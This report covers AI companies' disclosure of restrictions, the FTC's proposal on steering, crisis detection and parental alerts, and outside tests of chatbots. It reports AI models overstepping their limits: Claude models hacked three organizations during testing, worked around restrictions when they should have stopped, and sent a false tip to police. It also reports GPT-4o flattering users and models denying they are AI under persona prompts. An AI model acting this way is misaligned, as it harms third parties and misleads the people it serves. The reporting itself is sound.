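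In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches from Fable to Opus by about 85% in the company's tests, and that users should see far fewer on everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. A nurse reading this would know that the product has improved, but not how many of her questions Fable will still pass to Opus. According to the post, Anthropic accepted so many false alarms at first because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

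Anthropic originally handled requests for help with cutting-edge AI development very differently. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a paragraph about them in the model's 319-page system card. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". A developer could get a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the best Fable could produce.

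AI researchers found the paragraph within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the filters.

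Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But users couldn't tell which requests were affected, so any AI developer who got a poor answer had some reason to suspect sabotage. The practice is also hard to reconcile with the constitution Anthropic had published five months earlier, in which the company condemns almost exactly this behavior. Perhaps the company saw the constitution as rules for Claude's own choices and the weakening as a safeguard applied from outside, but a user who gets the weakened answer has no reason to care about that distinction.

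The system card helped people who never opened it, because specialists read it and complained. But the people affected were themselves AI specialists with large audiences. If a company hid a limit on advice about debt or disability benefits in a similar document, the people affected would be much less likely to find the limit.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Earlier AI cases, such as the one against DoNotPay, were about what companies claimed in advertisements, but the statement also covers how a company designs its product's answers.

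According to the law firm Covington's summary, Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC argues that companies have led people to expect AI systems to aim for accurate, objective and useful answers, as far as the technology allows. Companies have done this through their marketing and by offering AI as a tool for solving problems. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue another aim without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC's examples include changing answers to promote an ideology, satisfy political or public pressure, or avoid liability under a state law.

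In a passage in IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, the FTC acknowledges that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity and clarity, or may ask for something deliberately inaccurate as entertainment.

It also exempts hallucinations, because they result from the limits of the technology, not from a design decision. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls this "a sensible limiting principle". The exemption matches the distinction between motives and mistakes in the theory of persuasion. But it doesn't help a student who is given an invented reference, and invented references are probably much more common than secret ideological steering.

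Companies could avoid the problem by telling users about their aims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026), a notice buried in the terms of service would not count, and the more an aim conflicts with what users reasonably expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) says companies would have to disclose such aims repeatedly. Few of the chatbot laws described earlier are as strict about where a notice appears.

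An open refusal should rarely cause trouble under this theory, since the user can see that the product hasn't answered. Fable's original limit on AI development looks much closer to what the FTC describes, because it was deliberate and made answers worse, and Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of a very long document. ChatGPT's switch is harder to judge. The second model may have been more accurate than the first, and OpenAI could argue that most people expect a company to take extra care with someone in distress.

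The proposal also has a political purpose. In a December 2025 executive order directed partly against state AI laws, President Trump told the FTC to write it. The FTC (2026) singles out Colorado's AI law, which it says appears to force companies to change their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives. It argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it in this way.

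### Objections and present status

The open-internet group Public Knowledge, the activist group Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They support action against companies that lie about their products, but think the proposed statement would let the government judge which answers are accurate enough.

They begin with how developers build language models. Initial training produces a model of patterns in text, which is of little use until developers train it further to answer questions and behave in certain ways. Every stage involves human choices, so there is no neutral version for a company to depart from. An individual claim in an answer can be right or wrong, but they think calling a whole chatbot "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

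They therefore argue that the choices are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. They imagine the FTC telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They also object that the proposal singles out one side's ideas, such as "equity", and that a later administration could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate or vaccines. They say that forcing a company to announce that it puts ideology above accuracy would compel it to profess a belief rather than just state a fact.

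They also find no evidence for the FTC's account of what consumers expect. The FTC cites no survey, and in its own footnotes it quotes xAI promoting Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic promoting Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". These different promises suggest that customers can choose between products with different aims. This is a fair criticism of the evidence but a much less convincing defense of hidden changes. Someone who chose Claude because Anthropic called it safe had no way of knowing that Fable would weaken its answers about AI development.

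The three groups also challenge the FTC's authority, arguing that a policy statement lacks the force of law and can't override state legislation, and that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. Sayyed sees another weakness in the FTC's reasoning, because if a clear notice is enough to prevent deception, a company can obey the state law, tell its users, and still comply with federal law.

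The groups also expect biased enforcement. They point out that the administration feuded publicly with Anthropic but took no action against xAI over several incidents in which Grok's answers changed abruptly. They fear a vague standard would let officials pressure companies they dislike without bringing a case.

They suggest instead requiring companies to disclose facts that already exist, through standardized model cards and, for commercial models, system prompts. A company that publishes its prompt doesn't have to describe its own values or write anything new, so courts are more likely to uphold the requirement. They cite research from 2026 in which 89% of participants supported some level of openness about system prompts. A published prompt would have revealed the instruction about the airline's weather, but perhaps not Fable's filters.

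The proposal has changed nothing yet. Both FTC commissioners voted to publish it, and the public could comment until July 31. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposed statement with no effective date. Even a final version would only describe how the agency interprets a law that companies already have to obey. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) explains that it would not be a rule or create new duties.

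### Reasons for saying less

Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their restrictions private. Anthropic says skilled people who want to misuse its models already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a precise account of how a filter works would help them. They can also learn from a visible block that they have been detected. This was probably the best argument for Fable's hidden limit, since Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

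Businesses, however, have reasons to keep their system prompts private. A prompt may contain unreleased prices, the wording of a sales strategy, or instructions that took months to refine. An airline also shouldn't have to justify every rule to every customer who uses its chatbot, just as it doesn't have to when a person answers the phone.

Users who want to seek help elsewhere need to know only that the product has held something back and on what subject, not the reason, the wording of the instruction or how the filter works. Anthropic's help page names the restricted subjects in biology and cybersecurity, where the company considers misuse most dangerous, so security is a weak reason not to name less dangerous ones.

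Suppose a bank tells its chatbot not to discuss debt charities, and a customer who can't make their payments asks what they can do. If the chatbot says, "I can't advise on debt relief here," it reveals almost nothing about the bank's instructions, and the customer can call a charity. If it lists three of the bank's own loans instead, the instruction is no more confidential, but the customer may think those are the only options and borrow more.

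Sometimes the restricted topic is itself confidential. A manufacturer considering a recall might tell its chatbot not to discuss a particular heater, and a refusal that named the heater would reveal the possible recall. The chatbot could instead decline to discuss a broader subject, such as product safety, and direct the customer to a telephone line or a regulator. But if the heater might catch fire, the customer's interest in a warning far outweighs the manufacturer's interest in secrecy. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give basic safety information regardless of the manufacturer's instructions.

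## What companies say about human review and harmful outputs

Chatbot companies also have rules for what happens when a user writes something alarming. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that her family would be better off without her, software may flag the message, and the app may show her a helpline. An employee may read the conversation, and the company may contact her parents or the emergency services. Companies say a fair amount about what their systems are designed to do in such cases, but very little about how often or how quickly the systems do it.

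### How software flags a message

The software that detects signs of danger is often separate from the chatbot. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that a separate detection system, not Claude, produces the banner with crisis resources. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes an AI system built to find conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, a web page on the screen in its Atlas browser can be enough to trigger a crisis message, so the user may not have typed anything about distress.

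The girl's message is a hard case because it doesn't mention suicide. According to Futurism, Character.AI said in 2024 that its self-harm pop-up appeared when a user typed "certain phrases", and a list of phrases could easily miss hers. (In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats.) OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that ChatGPT now looks for patterns across a long conversation, or across several, because a single message may seem harmless. This should catch more cases like hers, but it also means the software uses what she wrote earlier.

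CHAI, a companion app, says that it scans every user message. OpenAI was less clear when it described its monitoring in August 2025. The German news site heise online reports in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it had to ask whether OpenAI scans all chats.

Detectors can miss dangerous conversations or flag harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains in a footnote that a system must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. False alarms are a severe problem because real crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 450 correct alarms and about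 10,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, 31% of its alarms would be correct.

Those detector rates are invented for the example. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic don't give the real ones in their public descriptions of these features. Meta and Anthropic do say they would rather raise a false alarm than miss someone. That is an easy choice for Anthropic, since a user can dismiss an unneeded banner. A false alarm at Meta is more serious, because the company can end up telling a parent that a child may be suicidal when she isn't.

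### The message the user sees

Companies describe the helpline message better than any other step. ChatGPT may show a small notice such as "Help is available", with a link to local helplines. Claude's banner can also offer a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit, and does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a "one-touch" panel for Google's Gemini that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line and stays available for the rest of the conversation. Google made the announcement a few months after a father sued the company over his son's death, according to CTV News.

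OpenAI and Anthropic both assure users that they don't send conversations to the helplines, something a frightened person might worry about. Anthropic adds that using the resources has no consequences for the user's account. Its help page also states that "Your Claude activity stays private", but the explanation that follows covers only the helplines and Koko. A user could take the sentence to mean that nobody at Anthropic can read the chat, which the page doesn't say.

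### Who reads the conversation

OpenAI has people review flagged conversations mainly for possible violence or self-harm. When software flags possible violence, trained staff read the exchange and the conversation around it, and may look at the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. In self-harm cases, reviewers look at the case before OpenAI alerts a parent or another contact.

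OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these reviewers as a "small team" and says the company tries to review safety notifications in under an hour. It doesn't say how many people are on the team, how often they meet the target, or whether they work through the night, which could affect whether the girl's parents get an alert at midnight or the next morning.

Meta says its staff will manually review every chat its AI flags before the company sends an alert. It makes this promise for the period while it is still improving its detection, so it may later drop the review. Parents would have good reason to want to know if it did, because the reviewers are meant to catch the software's mistakes.

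Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says human reviewers read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and to suggest better ones. They also read chats to keep the service safe and enforce its rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their own copy.

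When a company says that "human reviewers" may see a chat, the reviewer may be a contractor who grades answers and sees a message long after the user wrote it, with no account attached. Separating the chat from the account protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for the contractor to get help to them. A user who reads about "human reviewers" could mistakenly imagine that someone is watching over them.

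Google's in-app notice can also mislead users about how to avoid human review. The version in TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* says that people review some saved chats "to improve Google AI", and that users can stop this by turning off a setting. That is accurate, but only the longer privacy notice explains that Google still uses chats for safety purposes when the setting is off, "including with help from human reviewers". Someone who turned off the setting and then wrote about a crime or a suicide attempt might wrongly believe that nobody at Google could read it.

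Anthropic's published protocol describes only automatic detection for ordinary cases. The company has separate internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from another user, but it doesn't say who carries them out or what actions they allow.

### Whom the company contacts

The table covers what four companies say in their pages on crisis features and safety.

| Company | Human review in a possible crisis | Alert to family or another contact | Police or emergency services |
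|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before it sends a self-harm alert | A linked parent, or a contact whom an adult has chosen | Notifies police of imminent, credible threats to others |
| Meta | Of every flagged teen chat, for now | A parent who uses Instagram supervision | Building a way to report suicide risk, for adults and teenagers |
| Google | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned for ordinary detection | Not mentioned | Tells users how to call them |

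OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* is the most useful of these pages for a parent. It says that reviewers may alert parents to a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, and that OpenAI may also notify parents if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The alert names the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. The page also says that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

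The page also contains some limits that a parent could easily overlook. Alerts about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, so a teenager who raises the subject in ChatGPT Work won't set one off. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it. If the 15-year-old's parents never linked their account to hers, they will get no alerts from this system, and parents who haven't linked accounts are also the least likely to have read the page.

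Meta has a similar gap, because it alerts only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. It will alert those parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, Character.AI planned a different kind of report for parents, showing how much time a child spent on the site and which characters they talked to most. From that report, a parent might learn that a child had spent three hours with one character, but not that they had discussed suicide.

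OpenAI has changed its position on when to contact the police. In August 2025, it said it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, when it introduced parental controls, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services about a teenager, for example if it found an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. In an April 2026 post, it said that it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others, even if the user hasn't named a target or a time. OpenAI didn't say in that post what it had decided about teenagers whose parents it can't reach.

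Meta's plan goes further, since it would also cover adults who are a danger only to themselves. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025. But people usually write posts for others to see, and someone typing to a chatbot may not expect the police to come to their home.

### Three crisis protocols

Some of the crisis protocols that California requires operators to publish are hard to find. JanitorAI, a companion site, links to its California protocol at the bottom of its rules on self-harm content. Among the protocols for Claude, Inflection AI's chatbot Pi and CHAI, only Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* cites the California law. Anthropic's protocol for Claude ends with a warning about minors much like the one the law requires. CHAI's *Safety Center* has two short paragraphs under the heading "Self-Harm Prevention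 Protocol".

All three companies use software to detect signs of self-harm and then refer the user to crisis services. CHAI also refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply. Pi may interrupt the user or pause the chat for a while. Anthropic designed Claude to remain supportive and encourage the user to contact other people.

The protocols differ on this point. Anthropic's approach has some support from Meta, which asked more than 75 clinicians to review its chatbot's answers and is now trying to keep it from ending such conversations too abruptly. A pause could still be better when the conversation itself is making someone worse.

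The protocols give much less information about whether any of this works. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates its detection, and Inflection AI says it runs custom safety tests, but neither protocol includes results. Anthropic repeatedly calls its methods "evidence-based" without naming a study or a clinical scale. None of the three protocols specifies whether a person reads the conversation or whether the company might contact the user's family. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, raises the same problem with Gemini's crisis features in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. He asks who makes the decision when a crisis comes up, and how.

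All three products are for adults only, which is perhaps the most useful fact for a parent. A mother who finds Pi on her 15-year-old daughter's phone can learn that her daughter isn't supposed to have it, but not what Pi does differently for a child who has got past the age limit. She also shouldn't expect to hear from the company if her daughter is in danger.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

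In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to the figure of 800 million weekly users from ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| What the conversations contain | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
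| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. OpenAI warned that small changes in its methods could change the numbers a lot, because the conversations are so rare. It did not update the numbers in its two posts on alerts and enforcement from April and May 2026.

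These are rough estimates, but at this scale a "small team" can read only a fraction of the conversations. Spending ten minutes on each of 1.2 million people would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. OpenAI promises that a person will review self-harm concerns before it sends an alert, but it can send one only if the user has a linked parent or a trusted contact. Most of the other users in the first row probably see a helpline message without anyone at OpenAI reading what they wrote.

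OpenAI also published results from testing ChatGPT on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. It chose difficult cases, as it does for its system cards. The updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. Because the cases were difficult, the remaining 9% isn't the error rate in ordinary use. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time, but an answer could also fail the test for other reasons.

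OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm in real conversations had fallen by 65%, but didn't say from what level. Judging an answer unsatisfactory is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Without revealing anything about individual users, OpenAI could publish more useful figures for parents, such as the number of alerts it sends, the typical time between a message and an alert, and the share of alerts that were mistaken. Missed crises would be harder to count, although families' complaints would reveal some. California's yearly counts of crisis referrals won't show how often a person intervened, because a referral is only the helpline message.

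### Reading a conversation and approving a decision

In all of these systems, people review the chatbot's answers after it has given them. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to alert a parent, but nobody approves ChatGPT's reply before the child reads it. A company that advertises "human oversight" could mean review before or after the user sees the answer, and the difference matters more when an AI makes decisions that would normally need a professional.

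A pilot in Utah has used both kinds. Since October 5, 2026, the state has let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes how the supervision loosens as the pilot goes on:

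1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A physician would approve the 100th patient's prescription in advance but might not review the 101st patient's until that patient was already using the medication, even though both could get the same cream for the same skin problem on the same day. The 501st patient's prescription might not be individually reviewed at all. If the weekly sample covered one prescription in 20, for example, no physician would check the other 95%.

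"Physicians review our AI's prescriptions" would be a fair description of the program at every stage, but it would mislead most patients in the last stage. Patients need to know which stage they are in and whether anyone has looked at their case so they can decide whether to show the cream to their own doctor. One sentence next to the prescription would be enough: "An AI chose this treatment, and a physician has not reviewed it."

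The stages with less physician review may still be safe. If physicians agree with nearly all of the first 500 decisions, it is reasonable to check fewer, and acne creams are a sensible place to start. Patients could then learn how often physicians had changed the AI's choice, which would be more useful to them than the word "oversight".

### What companies say after something goes wrong

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed almost anything they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after it had finished releasing it. In an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had weakened the main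 signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The account also describes a mistake of judgement. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

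Readers can learn from OpenAI's post what went wrong, when, and what the company intended to change. The post is less useful to someone who left a job or stopped taking medication that week because ChatGPT had praised the idea, since they would have to come across it and realize that it applied to their own conversation. OpenAI could have reached them directly with a note at the top of chats from those days.

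In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic said that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. The company considered this more serious than similar behavior described in its earlier system cards. It also brought in METR, an independent group that tests AI models, for at least eight weeks.

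On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

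The tip ended up in spam, so it probably wasted little police time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. They had a good point, because a false lead in a murder case could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before Anthropic noticed. A fair judgment of the delay would depend on how much of it came after Anthropic found the tip, since a company has much less excuse for waiting once it knows.

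The two cases also suggest why some harms come to light faster than others. Many people saw GPT-4o's flattery within days and complained in public. The police had no obvious way to know that the tip came from an AI, so discovering this depended on Anthropic checking its own records.

Incident reports are also an awkward way to warn ordinary users. Someone who lets Claude use a browser would benefit from knowing that it has worked around restrictions, but may never read a technical investigation. Google gives a comparable warning in Gemini's privacy notice, saying that Gemini may unexpectedly make purchases or share a user's data, and telling users to supervise its web browsing closely. This advice is specific enough to act on, though a privacy notice is an odd place for it.

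Users may have to give up some privacy to report a harmful answer. If someone has turned off Gemini's activity setting and then submits feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats. Specially trained staff review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years without the user's account attached. Reviewers need some context to understand a complaint, but a person who reports one bad answer about medication may not realize that they are also sending unrelated chats, such as a conversation about their marriage from that morning.

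### Privacy and the fear of asking for help

Telling users more about review could discourage some of them from seeking help. If the girl knows that an employee may read her message and alert her mother, she may not write it. She may be better off if she talks to a friend or calls a helpline instead, but if she tells nobody, the chatbot can't direct her to the helpline.

Alerts can also do harm. A parent may react with anger, or may be the reason for the child's distress. OpenAI reduces this risk by leaving the conversation out of its alerts, although even a brief alert reveals that the child brought up self-harm. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts but also believes teenagers have a right to privacy. In Meta's announcement, he says that parents need to know if their child may be at risk, and that a careful review should come before an alert.

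Keeping quiet about review also has drawbacks, because users tend to find out anyway. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in the middle of a long blog post about mental health that it might report threats to the police. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described users as "incensed". Some of them would have objected to the practice wherever OpenAI had announced it, but people who learn about monitoring this way have reason to wonder what else a company hasn't told them.

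A vague notice may also frighten people more than a precise one. "We may review your chats and contact the authorities" could lead a depressed adult to think that any mention of suicide will bring the police. Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, it would not have, because the company reported only threats against others. A notice that explained this would have given that person less reason to stay silent.

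OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is a promising compromise for adults. Users choose the contact in advance, and that person must accept. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to talk to them first. OpenAI's page on parental controls doesn't promise teenagers a similar warning at the moment of danger, although California will require operators to tell children with linked accounts that an alert is possible.

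As with filters on restricted subjects, companies have a reason to keep their detection rules private, because someone planning an attack, or a teenager hiding suicidal thoughts, could use them to avoid notice. That reason doesn't apply to the number of alerts or how long they take. Meta already publishes a yearly total of its suicide referrals from Facebook and Instagram, and it could do the same for the alerts it sends to parents.

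## Tests: do products do what their makers say?

Outsiders can check some of what companies say by using the product. A researcher can ask a chatbot hundreds of medical questions and count the warnings, or open an account as a 13-year-old, write about suicide, and see whether the linked parent gets an alert. Many recent tests are of ChatGPT, probably because it is the most popular chatbot and OpenAI has made fairly specific promises to parents.

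### Medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models warn people who ask about their health. The researchers collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 on each of five subjects, and asked every model each question three times. They also showed models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

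They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said outright that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The table gives the results for the written questions.

| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Models from five companies |
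| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The years are the models' release years, since the team ran all the tests between February and April 2025. The starting figure is based on a single model, and the averages combine very different results. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The low 2025 figure is more reliable, because none of that year's four models went above 2.1%.

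Disclaimers were least common in answers about medication, appearing in 2.5% of them across all models and years. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medication. Patients might need a warning more when they ask about medication, because they can't easily check whether two medicines interact.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of images for which models gave disclaimers fell from 19.6% among 2023 models to 1.05% among 2025 models. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The decline at OpenAI is clear either way, since GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34% of mammograms and GPT-4.5 gave them for none.

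Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Among the individual image types, the correlation was statistically significant only for mammograms. Newer models were more accurate and less likely to warn, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The researchers consider the trend dangerous because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. A company could argue that more accurate models need fewer warnings, but this wouldn't explain why drug questions got so few.

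The count leaves out advice about what to do next and warnings displayed by the app, which patients may find more useful than a disclaimer in the answer. An answer that ended "Call your pharmacist before you take another dose" would count as having no disclaimer. The team also used the models through the API, not through apps, so it didn't see notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". ChatGPT users in 2025 would have had that general warning on the screen even when the answer contained none.

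Newer tests look more closely at whether chatbots direct people to help. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on support for teenagers' mental health. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that they handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but often failed to recognize other conditions, and it rated this use "Unacceptable". CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health* notes that the chatbots also didn't clearly disclose their limitations.

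Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) comes closest to filling the gap in the disclaimer study. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT in the app. In answers to 201 messages that psychiatrists judged to warrant a referral to help, ChatGPT urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult 94% of the time and named a specific kind of medical or mental health professional 58% of the time. A chatbot can therefore often tell people to see a doctor even if it almost never says that it isn't one. ChatGPT also referred teenagers to help in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD where the psychiatrists saw no need. Teenagers who get referrals that often may stop reading them.

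### Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI

Companies usually meet the legal duty to identify an AI by showing an on-screen notice. A phone call can't show one, and a business that builds a model into its own software can leave it out. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that models themselves should always admit to being an AI when a user directly asks.

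The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how often models now say they are AI when asked. They wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and combined them with 35 system prompts. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per model. They tested six models by text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hume's EVI, and one each from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice, using six synthetic voices for the questions. They counted an evasive answer, such as a joke about how deep the question was, as a failure.

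| What the system prompt told the model | How often text models said they were an AI |
|---|---|
| To be a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most models, much less often for EVI |
| To play a person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time for most models |
| To play that person and never break character | Less often still |
| To play that person and never say it is an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

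The drop in the second row is the most worrying, because those prompts contained no instruction to hide that the model was an AI. A shop that gives its help-desk chatbot a name and an age could, without intending to deceive anyone, end up with one that claims to be human. When the researchers added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked", models that had also been told to hide that they were AI still admitted it less than 25% of the time.

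Text results also predicted voice results poorly. GPT-4o disclosed more often when it spoke than when it wrote, while EVI disclosed more often in speech with some prompts and in text with others.

Gausen and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves, so their rates describe how models behave under those prompts, not how often any app on the market claims to be human. They also tested only single questions in English, and companies have since released newer models. Still, the results matter for laws like Washington's, which will require operators to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human. An operator can't comply just by choosing a model that is honest by default, because the operator's instructions to play a character may undo that honesty.

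### Parental alerts

In 2026, two groups tested whether OpenAI's alerts about self-harm and disordered eating reach parents with linked accounts.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning research group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, published its tests of ChatGPT in November as *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* gives the fullest account. The group set up four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Canada, the UK and Ireland. It linked each to a parent's account, waited at least a day, then asked each teen account the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Researchers checked the American and Canadian parents' accounts for at least five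 days after the test and found no alert.

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran a different test on more than a dozen new accounts, all linked to a parent. In conversations of up to an hour, testers played four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life. The institute also counted the alerts it got on accounts it had used for weeks.

| Accounts | What testers did | Alerts to parents |
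|---|---|---|
| Four accounts in four countries | 30 questions each, with follow-ups | Ireland two, UK one, US and Canada none |
| More than a dozen new US accounts | Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour | None |
| One US account, before the teen version launched | 990 prompts over several weeks | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis message |
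| One US account, after the launch | 450 prompts | Two, both within an hour of testing on the subject |

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying history rather than on how serious a single message is. OpenAI disagreed and said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and some for less, and it stood by its interpretation.

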